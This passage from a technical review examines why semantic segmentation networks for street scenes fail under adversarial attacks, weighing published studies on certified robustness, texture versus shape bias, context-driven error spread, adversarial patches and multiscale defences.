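The $\sqrt{2}$ arises because the smallest change to the scores that flips a pixel's label lowers the leading score by half the margin and raises the runner-up by the other half. A single run of the network gives the radius for every pixel. Certifying a Cityscapes image took about a tenth of a second, compared with about a minute for randomized smoothing.

Since $L$ is the same everywhere, the certified radius is proportional to the margin, so if margins are small along outlines, the certified radii there must be small too. But this assumes that gradients are equal across pixels instead of testing whether they are. The true gradient at a pixel may be much smaller than $L$ permits, so a small radius doesn't prove that the pixel is easy to flip.

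The calculation treats the other assumption, that one perturbation serves all pixels, quite differently from the illustration. The budget limits the total change in the output, and the squared changes at separate pixels add up. An attacker with an l-2 budget of $\epsilon$ can therefore flip a set of pixels only if

$$\sum_i R_i^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

A budget of 0.1 permits 100 pixels with a radius of 0.01 each, or four with a radius of 0.05. Each added pixel uses part of the budget, so the worst-case attack takes the pixels with the smallest margins first. In such a network, the attacker's best plan, at least in theory, is to start along the low-margin outlines and work inward.

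For square Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, Massena and colleagues certified an accuracy of 81.8% at a budget of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17. These figures combine boundary and interior pixels, so they can't confirm that outlines are weaker. Protection can also be very uneven across classes. If the attacker uses the whole budget on the class "person", the guaranteed IoU for that class falls from 47.4% without an attack to 31.8% at a budget of 0.01, 11.4% at 0.05 and 3.8% at 0.1. Actual attacks might not lower the IoU this far. On photographs of pets, the strongest attacks that Massena and colleagues tried did less damage than the certificates allowed for, and the gap grew with the budget.

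### What attacks do to interiors

A direct test would be to attack a network and count the new errors by distance from the nearest boundary. None of the Cityscapes attack studies discussed so far reports such a count. Song and colleagues expect boundary pixels to be weak, but they sorted pixels by confidence instead.

Maag and Fischer (2024) come closest in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, with an observation about what attacked label maps look like. They ran single-step and iterative attacks on DeepLabv3+ and HRNet with half-resolution Cityscapes images, at perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They tried to detect attacks from the network's uncertainty, expecting less certain predictions on attacked images. Detection worked less well for the untargeted iterative attack, even though the attack was strong. Under this attack, the network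 predicted only a few classes, often with low uncertainty over large connected areas.

Whole regions had taken on a new label, not just the pixels along object edges. The network was confident about many of these regions, so the margin at those pixels had fallen more than slightly below zero. This observation comes from inspection, without measurements of the regions' size or the number of frames affected.

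On Pascal VOC, their iterative attack at 8/255 raised the share of wrong pixels from 3% to 75%. Boundary pixels make up only about 9% of the image in PASCAL-Context, which labels the same kind of photographs with more classes, so most of the errors must be in interiors. Even the single-step attack, which made about 18% of pixels wrong, probably reached beyond the boundaries.

The same arithmetic applies to the Cityscapes results of Matyasko and colleagues. At a quarter of a grey level, more than 93% of the ordinary PSPNet's labels were wrong, about six times as many pixels as the boundary band holds. Their DDC-AT version, trained partly on perturbed images, had 37% of its labels wrong at that budget. If boundary pixels make up 15% of those images as well, more than half of its errors must have been in interiors, even if every single boundary pixel was wrong. (They attacked the central part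 of each frame, where the share may be somewhat different.)

Attacks at these budgets therefore affect object interiors as well as outlines. Attacks with smaller budgets, perhaps a tenth of a grey level or less for an ordinary network, may still affect mainly the outlines.

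## Do segmentation networks fail because they rely on texture?

A network could label a road from its texture, without using its outline. Asphalt has a fine grain, foliage is mottled and facades have repeating windows, so a small patch from the middle of a region is often enough to identify its class. If networks label large regions this way, they are easy to attack, because even a small perturbation can overwrite such faint patterns, perhaps with one that the network associates with another class.

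Reliance on texture would explain why a whole road can lose its label while its edges stay visible in the photograph. But this explanation needs evidence both that segmentation networks depend on texture and that this dependence causes their vulnerability.

### An idea from image classification

The idea that networks rely on texture comes from research on those that give one label to a whole image. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested such networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to choose the class of the texture, whereas people mostly go by shape. The researchers also repainted the training images in the styles of various paintings, which changes the textures but largely preserves the shapes. Networks trained on these images relied more on shape and handled noise and blur better, an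 improvement the researchers attributed to the greater use of shape.

According to the survey *Recent Advances in Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhang and Zhu found that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on shapes and edges than ordinary ones do. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also reports a strong shape bias in such networks. Both results show that training for robustness can increase the use of shape, but they don't show that relying more on shape makes a network robust. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found the highest adversarial robustness in adversarially trained models that used shape and texture about equally, and suggests that a stronger shape bias may limit robustness.

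The first claim is also in dispute. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that images with conflicting cues force an artificial choice. They suppressed one cue at a time and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape features. Networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, so results from everyday photographs may not carry over to street scenes.

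### What a network can learn from one cue

Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, trained networks on Cityscapes images with some of the information removed. To remove texture, they used edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, smoothing surfaces but keeping outlines. To remove shape, they cut out patches of each class, stitched them into mosaics, and used the mosaics to fill randomly shaped cells, which the network had to label. A third version reduced each image to a line drawing of its outlines, and a fourth limited the network's input to one pixel at a time.

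Every network was trained from scratch and tested on ordinary Cityscapes images. The table shows the results for DeepLabV3, a convolutional network, and SegFormer, a transformer.

| Information in the training images | DeepLabV3 mIoU (%) | SegFormer mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Shape and colour | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Shape and brightness | 27.9 | 39.0 |
| Texture and colour | 20.1 | 31.9 |
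| Texture and brightness | 17.9 | 29.0 |
| Outlines only | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Colour of a single pixel (separate small network) | 11.3 | not tested |

Networks trained on shape and colour scored much higher than those trained on texture and colour. However, some of the low scores are misleading because the networks were tested on a kind of image they had not been trained on. When Mütze and colleagues converted the test images to line drawings as well, the DeepLabV3 trained only on outlines scored 55.8%. The texture networks were also at a disadvantage because any class could lie next to any other in their training images, so they could not learn that sky is usually at the top and road at the bottom.

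The mIoU also does not show how much of an image a network can label from texture. The convolutional network trained on texture and colour labelled 72% of pixels correctly, compared with 86% for the one trained on shape and colour. The texture network did best on road, vegetation and buildings, which cover large areas, while the shape network could segment most of the 19 classes. Within four pixels of a boundary, the texture network labelled 37% of pixels correctly and the shape network 56%. Farther than that from a boundary, the figures were 75% and 89%.

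So texture is enough to label much of the road and the buildings, as the hypothesis requires, but shape and colour do better even there. When Mütze and colleagues trained another network to combine the two sets of predictions, it gave more weight to shape near boundaries and to texture inside large regions.

The result was different on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, where the texture network reached 90% accuracy in interiors and the shape network reached 83%. Mütze and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's small number of distinctive surface patterns. An attack study that used only simulated streets could therefore overstate the role of texture.

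These experiments measure what a network can learn when other cues are removed. A network trained on ordinary images has all the cues and may use them in different proportions.

### What trained networks use

In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) instead changed the test images given to 23 networks trained on ordinary images. They removed texture with the same kind of diffusion. To disrupt shape, they divided each image into irregular cells and filled each cell with a piece from elsewhere in the image, moving the labels along with the pixels.

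Let $Q_S$ be a network's mIoU on the smoothed images and $Q_T$ its mIoU on the shuffled ones. The shape score is

$$S = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s + Q_T/t}$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the averages of $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ over the tested networks, about 26% and 36% on Cityscapes. PSPNet, the design that Matyasko and colleagues attacked, scored 77.9% on ordinary images, 15.4% on smoothed ones and 36.6% on shuffled ones. Its shape score is 0.37. DeepLabV3+ had a score of 0.42, while three transformers ranged from 0.57 to 0.65.

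A shape score of 0.5 describes a typical network in this collection, so it doesn't mean that a network uses shape and texture equally. SegFormer has a shape score of 0.58, even though it did slightly better on shuffled images (40.0%) than on smoothed ones (39.2%). Still, the raw results show that convolutional networks can label much of a scene from local patches and do badly when surfaces lose their texture. This fits the first claim of the hypothesis, though smoothed images look unlike anything in the training data.

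Heinert and colleagues then tested the networks on images with reduced contrast, blur, noise and similar corruptions. With the finest shuffling, the rank correlation between shape score and average robustness was 0.81 on Cityscapes. Much of this correlation may reflect the difference between transformers and other networks. Among the nine networks in their main comparison, the three transformers kept 53% to 57% of their mIoU on average, and the other six kept 40% to 43%. Within each group, networks with higher shape scores were not consistently more robust. SETR had the highest shape score of the transformers but was the least robust of them, and DeepLabV3+ had the second-lowest score of the other six but was the most robust. Perhaps transformers happen to have both higher shape scores and greater robustness, without one causing the other.

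None of these tests involved an adversarial attack.

### Training on repainted streets

In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) adapted the repainting method to Cityscapes. They attacked networks trained on ordinary and repainted street images and compared them.

The method passes a street image and a painting through the early layers of an image classifier. For each feature, it then gives the street image the average and spread that the feature has in the painting. If $f$ is a feature value in the street image, the new value is

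$$z = \sigma_p\,\frac{f-\mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \mu_p$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the street image, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ those in the painting. If the feature has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in the street, and 10 and 5 in the painting, a value of 6 becomes 15. It is one standard deviation above the mean both before and after. A decoder turns the new features back into an image in which cars and buildings keep their positions but have the colours and brushwork of the painting. The original label map still applies.

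Hamscher and colleagues either repainted the whole image in one style or divided it into 4, 8, 16 or 32 irregular cells and repainted each in the style of its own painting. The cell borders introduce sudden texture changes unrelated to the labels. In some versions with 16 cells, they repainted only about a quarter, a half or three quarters of the cells. They trained DeepLabV3+ and a small SegFormer from scratch, three times for each version.

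Repainting all 16 cells raised DeepLabV3+'s shape score from 0.48 to 0.79. Its mIoU rose from 19.9% to 41.4% on smoothed images and fell from 29.8% to 15.9% on shuffled ones. Both changes indicate that it relied less on texture. For SegFormer, which already relied more on shape, repainting the whole image in one style raised its shape score from 0.65 to 0.81.

This lowered accuracy on ordinary images, from 74.4% to 63.4% mIoU for DeepLabV3+ and from 67.8% to 59.2% for SegFormer. The losses varied widely by class and were largest where we would least expect them if the texture hypothesis were true. In DeepLabV3+, IoU fell only slightly for road (98.0% to 96.8%), vegetation (91.8% to 89.1%) and buildings (92.0% to 88.4%), but much further for buses (82.8% to 56.6%) and motorcycles (59.7% to 33.9%).

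The network labelled roads almost perfectly although it had never seen normal asphalt in training, so it does not need asphalt's ordinary appearance to recognise them. The repainting may preserve some differences in surface, though (a road probably stays smoother than a hedge). Buses and motorcycles are rare in Cityscapes, which may explain their losses better than any special need for texture.

### A weak attack

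Hamscher and colleagues attacked the networks with an untargeted version of the fast gradient sign method and a targeted version that aims for the class the network considers least likely, both at strengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 grey levels. For each network, they divided accuracy under attack by accuracy on clean images and averaged this ratio over the five strengths. Training on repainted images improved this relative accuracy by up to 58% under the untargeted attack and up to 61% under the targeted one.

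Both attacks take a single step, and in Maag and Fischer's tests such an attack did far less damage than an iterative one. Both attacks were also weak against SegFormer. After repainting, its accuracy fell to about 80% of the clean value at the smallest perturbation strength and then hardly changed up to 32 grey levels. Under the targeted attack, its accuracy rose as the perturbations grew.

An attacker allowed to change pixels by up to 32 grey levels could still change them by only two, so a larger budget can't raise the true worst-case accuracy. If the measured accuracy stays flat or rises as the budget grows, the attack is missing more damaging perturbations. Hamscher and colleagues suggest that the steps may have overshot. The strongest attacks on ordinary networks take hundreds of steps, and these experiments don't show whether a network trained on repainted streets would do any better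 against them.

The evidence therefore shows only that repainting makes these networks harder to fool with one large gradient step. The networks may depend less on faint patterns, or the gradient at the original image may have become less reliable for finding errors. A many-step attack with a loss that ignores pixels the network already misclassifies would help distinguish these explanations.

### Less texture, or more variety?

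Even if the gain held up against stronger attacks, reduced reliance on texture might not be the cause. Repainting also exposes the network to far more varied images, and variety in training often helps by itself. The comparisons in the study by Hamscher and colleagues are useful here because some of their networks relied heavily on shape after training on images smoothed by diffusion, with no paintings.

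| Training images for DeepLabV3+ | Shape score | Clean mIoU (%) | Robustness to the single-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.48 | 74.4 | Baseline |
| 16 cells, about 25% repainted | 0.61 | 71.9 | Among the highest |
| 16 cells, about 50% repainted | 0.66 | 71.1 | Among the highest |
| 16 cells, about 75% repainted | 0.68 | 66.2 | Above baseline |
| 16 cells, all repainted | 0.79 | 63.4 | Above baseline |
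| Whole image in one style | 0.77 | 59.9 | Below baseline |
| Mild smoothing | 0.84 | 52.4 | Below baseline |
| Strong smoothing | 0.86 | 45.6 | Below baseline |

Reliance on shape doesn't seem to explain the robustness. For both SegFormer and DeepLabV3+, training on smoothed images produced the highest shape scores but the least robust networks. Those scores are somewhat inflated because the shape test uses the same kind of smoothing. That overlap doesn't affect the scores for whole-image repainting, which also left DeepLabV3+ more vulnerable than ordinary training did.

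Removing texture and randomising it may teach a network different things. A network trained on repainted cells sees many fine patterns that carry no information about the class, so it probably learns to ignore them. A network trained on smooth surfaces rarely sees fine patterns, so it probably doesn't learn to ignore the ones an adversarial perturbation adds. This is a guess, but it would explain the poor results from training on smoothed images, which the shape explanation does not.

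Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, had already separated the two explanations for image classification. They trained networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using ordinary images, repainted images, or drawings of the edges. All but the ordinary network also received ordinary images in a second stage of training. The edge network relied most on shape but was the least robust. It classified 46 of 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture by their shape, compared with 34 for the repainted version and 11 for the ordinary network. Under noise, blur and other corruptions, its average accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 77.6% for the repainted version and 64.7% for the ordinary network.

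The best result, 79.0%, came from a network trained on a blend of natural photographs and repainted edge drawings, and that network chose the shape only 22 times. Taking the styles from other photographs instead of paintings worked nearly as well. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product. They tested corruptions, not attacks, so their result can't settle whether the same is true for adversarial perturbations. But it removes the main reason for assuming that a network with more shape bias must be more robust.

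Relying on shape would not necessarily make a network safe either. A network has to detect outlines from differences in brightness, and an attacker can follow the gradient through the features that do this just as well as through those that respond to texture. Metzen and colleagues added faint lines to an image that made the network output the segmentation of a different street. Those lines may have worked as imitation outlines as much as imitation texture.

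Researchers could test the role of texture without retraining the network. They could attack a frame, shuffle its pieces as Heinert and colleagues do, and examine the pieces that the network labels correctly when the clean frame is shuffled the same way. If a piece of attacked road keeps its wrong label in its new surroundings, the perturbation is probably acting as a local texture. If the network labels the piece correctly again, the attack depended on the piece's original surroundings.

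### The off-road case

Grass, smooth trail and rough trail often differ more in surface than in outline, so forest tracks might be a better place to look for failures caused by reliance on texture. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024) trained two networks, U-Net and LinkNet, on 1,442 off-road images with ten classes. Both had an IoU of 69% on validation images. PGD attacks lowered U-Net's IoU on test images to 48% under an l-2 limit and 39% under an l-infinity limit, and LinkNet's to 60% and 58%. The paper lists an attack budget of 10 but not its scale, so these figures can't be compared with the Cityscapes results.

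In their main experiment, Deoli and colleagues tried to remove fragile features from the training data. For each training image, they altered a different image until an adversarially trained network's internal features for it were similar to those for the training image. The altered image should then contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. Fragile features aren't necessarily textures, though, and they measured neither texture nor shape.

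Networks trained normally on the altered images had a validation IoU of 57% to 60%, about ten points lower than before, and their label maps looked poor. A shorter version of the study, *Evaluation of Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks* (Deoli, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), nevertheless describes the scores as "considerably improved". The researchers did not attack these networks, so the experiment does not show whether removing the fragile features made the networks more robust.

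## Why does predicting every pixel make a network fragile?

The form of a network's output, as well as the cues it has learned to use, may expose it to attack. Unlike an image classifier, a segmentation network has to label each of the two million pixels in a Cityscapes frame, and its layers shrink the image and then enlarge it again. Some of these properties make an attack easier, while others make it harder.

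Attacks on classifiers and segmentation networks also have to be judged differently. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the image's one label, but an attack on a segmentation network can do serious harm by relabelling a single pedestrian. A segmentation network with 22% accuracy under attack scores higher than a classifier with 0%, but its label map is probably still useless.

### One perturbation for two million labels

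The attacker has to change every label with a single perturbation, and different pixels can call for opposite changes. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, estimated the cost of this conflict by treating each pixel as a separate task. An attack on $M$ pixels follows the average of their $M$ loss gradients. If those gradients are independent, have zero mean and are about equally large, they partly cancel, and the l-2 length of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. If the average correlation between two pixels' gradients is $\rho$, the length relative to that of a single gradient is

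$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

For two million independent pixels, this is about 0.0007, so the attack would have almost no gradient to follow. With a correlation of 0.01, it rises to 0.1, and adding more pixels hardly lowers it. Two pixels on the same road share a class, a texture and much of the surrounding image, so their gradients are probably correlated much more strongly than that.

Mao and colleagues tested the idea on a Cityscapes network by attacking random subsets of its output pixels. The more pixels they attacked at once, the smaller the average gradient became and the more pixels kept their labels. The gain slowed as they added pixels, which they attribute to the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

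Their proof uses the l-2 norm, supposedly without loss of generality, but the choice matters. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, describe the attacker's problem as dividing a budget. Suppose each label depends on a separate part of the image, and flipping it takes a perturbation of l-2 size 0.01. Flipping 100 labels then takes $0.01\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and flipping two million takes about 14. Under an l-infinity limit, however, the attacker can use the full budget in every part of the image at once, so flipping one label doesn't make it harder to flip another that depends on a different part. It does so only when the two labels share inputs and need opposite changes to them.

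In practice, the conflict doesn't protect an ordinary network. Matyasko and colleagues left PSPNet with no correct labels using a perturbation of one grey level. Mao and colleagues attacked a smaller segmentation network with a perturbation of 4/255, which lowered its mIoU from 48.6% to 13.0% after 10 steps and 10.2% after 100. An attack aimed more directly at mIoU lowered it to 5.0%.

A classifier usually averages its last grid of features over the whole image before choosing a label. On a 7 by 7 grid, this divides an error in a single cell by 49. A segmentation network scores each cell separately, so the same error can flip the labels there. But averaging helps only against errors confined to a few cells. If an attacker shifts all 49 cells by the same small amount in a harmful direction, the average shifts by that amount too. The lack of averaging can explain why local errors reach the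 label map, but it hardly explains why networks are vulnerable in the first place, since classifiers are easy to attack as well.

### Shrinking the image and enlarging it again

Each time the encoder lowers the resolution, it can turn a fine pattern into a broad one, an effect called aliasing. For example, if a perturbation alternates along a row between +2 and −2 grey levels, a layer that keeps every second value can turn it into a uniform brightening of +2. If the layer first averages neighbouring pairs, the pattern cancels to zero. Real encoders apply learned filters before they discard values, so they fall somewhere between these two cases. Agnihotri and colleagues cite several studies in which aliasing made image classifiers less stable. The usual remedy is to blur before downsampling.

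Many networks compute their class scores after the encoder, on a grid coarser than the image. If the grid is 8 times coarser in each direction, a Cityscapes frame has 32,768 cells of 64 pixels each. At 16 times coarser, it has 8,192 cells of 256 pixels each. When the decoder does little more than enlarge these scores, an attacker can succeed by flipping a few thousand cells rather than two million separate pixel labels.

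The enlargement can spread an error or contain it. Suppose the cells are 8 pixels apart, the decoder interpolates linearly, and the same two classes compete throughout. If the wrong cell has a margin of −10 and its neighbours +5, the error extends two thirds of the way to each neighbour, or about 5 pixels. With margins of −2 and +10, it extends only 1.3 pixels. A confident error therefore spreads into the neighbouring cells, while a weak, isolated one almost disappears.

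Decoders that rebuild detail often use skip connections, which carry features from early layers directly to later ones. Early features locate outlines accurately because the network has not yet downsampled them much. For the same reason, they still contain the fine detail of the perturbation, which further downsampling might have averaged away. A decoder without skip connections would avoid that disturbance but locate outlines less accurately. No experiment described here removes only the skip connections, so it is unclear how much of the damage passes through them.

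Agnihotri and colleagues tested the enlargement step. Their network for Pascal VOC enlarges its features with transposed convolutions, in which each coarse value adds a small learned pattern to the finer grid. Where these patterns overlap unevenly, they leave a grid-like artefact. For instance, if the patterns are three values wide and placed two apart, the positions along a row alternately receive one contribution and two. The researchers expected wider patterns to reduce these artefacts and give the network more context for filling in detail. They compared several ways of enlarging the features and also tried larger filters in the decoder layers that don't enlarge them. The table gives mIoU without an attack, under the single-step fast gradient sign method, and under 20 steps of SegPGD. Both attacks are limited to about 8/255.

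| Change to the decoder | Clean (%) | Single step (%) | 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed convolution, 2 by 2 (baseline) | 78.3 | 47.0 | 5.5 |
| Transposed convolution, 7 by 7 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 7.2 |
| Transposed convolution, 11 by 11 plus 3 by 3 | 79.3 | 51.3 | 7.1 |
| Pixel shuffle (rearranges channels into pixels) | 78.5 | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| Nearest neighbour (copies each value) | 78.4 | 46.1 | 7.7 |
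| Baseline with 11 by 11 plus 3 by 3 filters in other decoder layers | 77.2 | 37.9 | 2.2 |

Wider transposed convolutions helped by about four points against the single-step attack but by less than two against the 20-step attack, where copying each value did slightly better. Larger filters elsewhere in the decoder made the network weaker under both attacks, so filter size alone doesn't explain the gains. The upsampling method affects the damage, but every version lost at least 90% of its mIoU under the 20-step attack, so poor upsampling can't be the main cause of the collapse.

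### Errors that travel

The receptive field of a pixel's label is the part of the image that can influence it. In a deep convolutional network, this can in principle be most of the frame, but Schuchardt and colleagues note that such networks often rely mainly on a small region around each pixel. Newer designs widen that region. PSPNet averages features over large areas, up to the whole image, and makes the averages available at every position. PSANet connects each position to all the others, and DANet uses attention, a weighted sum over all positions. This context helps the network tell a road from a pavement of the same grey, but it also means that a distant perturbation can affect a pixel's label.

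In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) measured how far a perturbation's influence extends. They changed only static background, such as road and buildings, in half-resolution Cityscapes frames, and tried to make the networks give vehicles and other moving objects the label of the nearest background. They barred the attack from changing any pixel within 50, 100 or 150 pixels of such an object. FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet shared the same encoder design, so differences between their results mostly reflect how they use context. DRN widens its receptive field with dilated convolutions, which are filters with gaps between the values they read.

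The middle columns show the share of object pixels that took the intended background label under an l-infinity attack. The attack stopped at 90%, so the share could not go higher. The last column is from a different experiment, in which the attack tried to change all labels using one fixed patch at the centre that covered 9% of every frame.

| Network | Clean mIoU (%) | No gap (%) | 50 pixels away (%) | 100 pixels away (%) | 150 pixels away (%) | Labels changed by the patch (%) |
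|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| DRN | 64 | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 | 28 |
| DANet | 67 | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 | 42 |
| PSPNet | 73 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 | 83 |
| PSANet | 72 | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 | 90 |

At a distance of 100 pixels, about a fifth of the frame height, the attack still relabelled more than half of the object pixels in PSPNet and PSANet but none in FCN. In a related test that allowed changes anywhere in the background, FCN wasn't protected by a weaker perturbation, since its largest change was about 18 grey levels, compared with 8 for PSPNet and 5 for PSANet. More than 98% of the labels outside the targeted objects stayed the same, but the attack's loss rewarded keeping them unchanged.

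Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but the table fits this only roughly. DRN is slightly less accurate than FCN on clean images but easier to attack from a distance, and DANet is hardly more accurate than FCN but far more sensitive. The size of the image area a network uses to label each pixel seems to predict its sensitivity better than its accuracy does.

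A smaller patch does less damage. One covering 2.3% of the frame changed 60% of PSANet's labels but only 11% of PSPNet's. These patches were fairly strong, changing pixels by up to about 77 grey levels, so their effects are not comparable with those of a faint perturbation of the whole image.

### When the surroundings help

The connections that spread errors can also correct them. If rain covers part of a car, the visible road and the rest of the car are good evidence of what the rain hides. *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects on 14 Cityscapes networks by disturbing only part of each frame and scoring the disturbed and untouched regions separately.

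For the natural corruptions, the researchers divided each frame into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels and corrupted about half of them. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the average accuracy of the transformer SegFormer-B1 fell from 80.9% on clean frames to 42.2% inside the noisy tiles and 77.7% outside. PSPNet fell from 81.6% to 15.6% inside and 59.8% outside. The noise thus damaged PSPNet's labels outside the noisy tiles as well, while SegFormer lost little accuracy there and kept much more of it inside them. The researchers attribute SegFormer's advantage to attention, which can draw on the clean regions. But the benefit depended on the type of corruption. Under the heaviest artificial snow, SegFormer-B1 scored 21.1% inside the affected tiles, less than a convolutional DeepLabV3 (25.2%).

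Under attack, the order reversed. A perturbed 100-by-100-pixel square at the centre of the frame lowered a transformer's accuracy outside the square from 73% to 25% at 16/255 and 17% at 32/255. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet encoder was much more robust. Moving a larger square to a corner made little difference to the transformers, whereas the effect on convolutional networks varied more. The reversal is consistent with the noise results because noise isn't designed to mislead, so a network that can use the whole frame still has plenty of good evidence elsewhere, whereas an attacker designs the square to be the evidence used to classify distant cells.

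The accuracies under attack combine three attacks on the same square, each aimed at pixels that the earlier ones had failed to flip. A pixel counts as wrong if any of the three flipped it, so a single attacked image may contain fewer errors than these accuracies suggest. With a 200 by 200 square at 16/255, one attack removed about 60% of SegFormer's accuracy outside the square, and five attacks together removed about 95%. Nearly every pixel was therefore vulnerable to some perturbation of the square.

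Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues take this as evidence that fooling different pixels requires conflicting perturbations. In one frame, attacks on road, sky and car produced quite different label maps, and an attack on everything produced a map much like the one from the attack on road, probably because road covered most of the frame. But the conflict may be partly due to stopping the attacks too early, since each ran for only 50 steps and running 200 or more did further damage. In an example with PSPNet, the third attack affected the entire image by itself, so such a perturbation existed even though the first two attacks had not found it.

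### Patches in the street

A patch that an attacker prints and puts up beside the road has to work from many angles and distances. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested such patches first in digital images and then on a real street. Unlike a faint perturbation, a patch can contain any colours, so anyone can see it.

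The first tests used full-size Cityscapes frames and a patch of 200 by 400 pixels, which covers 3.8% of the frame. Since any patch hides part of the scene, the fair baseline is a patch of random colours. With the random patch, PSPNet had an mIoU of 73%. A patch computed for one fixed position at the centre lowered this to 0%, and one computed to withstand changes in position, size and noise lowered it to 23%. ICNet again lost much less, falling from 67% with the random patch to 45% and 50% with the other two.

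In the CARLA driving simulator, the researchers put the patches on a 3.75 by 7.5 metre billboard. Patches computed for a fixed position had almost no effect. The most effective patches, computed from the exact geometry of the scene, lowered BiSeNet's mIoU from 44% to 31% at one location but only from 47% to 45% at another. The researchers also printed a patch for ICNet as a 1 by 2 metre poster. In the frame they show, it corrupted a considerable area of the label map but left distant parts unaffected. Its effect weakened as the camera moved away.

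Nesti and colleagues conclude that segmentation networks are harder to fool with patches than classifiers are, and question how relevant such attacks are in practice. Their results support some doubt about printed patches, but they tested PSPNet only on digital images. Their printed poster targeted ICNet, which they considered the most robust of their networks on Cityscapes. The poster's effect did not spread far in ICNet's output, but this is weak evidence about a network that gathers context from the whole frame.

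An attack that changes many labels can't necessarily choose what they become. In a Cityscapes example from *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks* (Kontár and Horváth, 2022), a patch of just 2 by 2 pixels on a parked car's headlamp changed 7,461 labels in DeepLabV3's output. Kontár and Horváth argue that such a patch can't produce every possible label map over an area that large. Their proof counts the network's linear regions, the sets of inputs within which its scores change linearly, and wrongly assumes that each label map needs a separate region. Two classes' scores can cross within a single region, so one region can produce more than one label map.

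A simpler count leads to the same conclusion. A 2 by 2 patch has 12 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about $8 \times 10^{28}$ different patches. With 19 classes, 23 pixels already have more possible labellings than that. An attacker can therefore use the patch to disturb thousands of labels, but can't choose them freely. This limit doesn't apply to a perturbation of the whole image, even if each colour value changes by at most one grey level. Each value can go down, stay the same or go up, so each pixel has 27 versions (away from pure black and white), which is more than its 19 possible labels. Counting therefore can't rule out any label map, though it doesn't prove that every one is reachable.

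### Several scales, smoother labels

If one wrong cell can spoil an area, it seems sensible to use more evidence before labelling it. Arnab and colleagues tested two ways of doing this and recommended multiscale DeepLab v2 partly because of the results. That network combines its predictions from three image sizes. Under a single-step attack at 8/255 on Pascal VOC, it kept 53.1% of its clean IoU, while the same network working at one size kept 37% to 40%. Under their iterative attack, it kept 21.5%, compared with 15.5% to 18.0% at a single size. An iterative attack computed for all three sizes is therefore only slightly less effective than one against a single-size network.

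They found the same pattern when they altered the image before labelling it. Random JPEG compression left the multiscale network with an IoU of 47.7% if the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker averaged the gradient over many random compressions, the IoU was 19.7%, close to the 15.5% without compression. For blurring, the figures were 43.5% and 18.4%. Changing the scale or texture of the image disrupts a perturbation computed without accounting for that change, but offers little protection against one that does account for it.

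Conditional random fields smooth the label map, which can correct an isolated wrong label when the pixels around it are labelled correctly. If an attack has relabelled the whole road, the surrounding labels are wrong too, and smoothing keeps the error. Arnab and colleagues did measure some protection from conditional random fields, but it came from overconfident predictions, which weaken the gradient that attacks rely on. The protection vanished under attacks that target the least likely class, because the loss is then large and the gradient strong however confident the network is.

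Later work supports some of these findings better than others. The warning that random fields only seem to help is consistent with later findings on attacks that use cross-entropy. Arnab and colleagues also found that adding a context module to one network made it slightly less robust, which is consistent with the much larger effects that Nakka and Salzmann measured for distant perturbations. The ranking of architectures has less support. In the stronger tests by Halmosi and colleagues, ordinary PSPNet and DeepLabv3 networks failed equally. Those tests did not include the multiscale DeepLab v2, but its small lead under a 10-step attack is a weak reason to choose it for a car.

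## Why are lane markings, poles and other thin structures so easily lost?

A boundary error that hardly affects a car's IoU can erase a pole. Suppose a network correctly segments a pole 6 pixels wide, and an attack removes one pixel from each long side of the predicted region. Four of the six pixels in each row remain, so the pole's IoU falls to 4/6, or 0.67. If the attack removes three pixels from each side, the pole disappears from the prediction. A car of 200 by 120 pixels still has an IoU of 0.97 after losing one pixel all round, and 0.92 after losing three.

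For a long object of width $w$ that loses $k$ pixels from each side,

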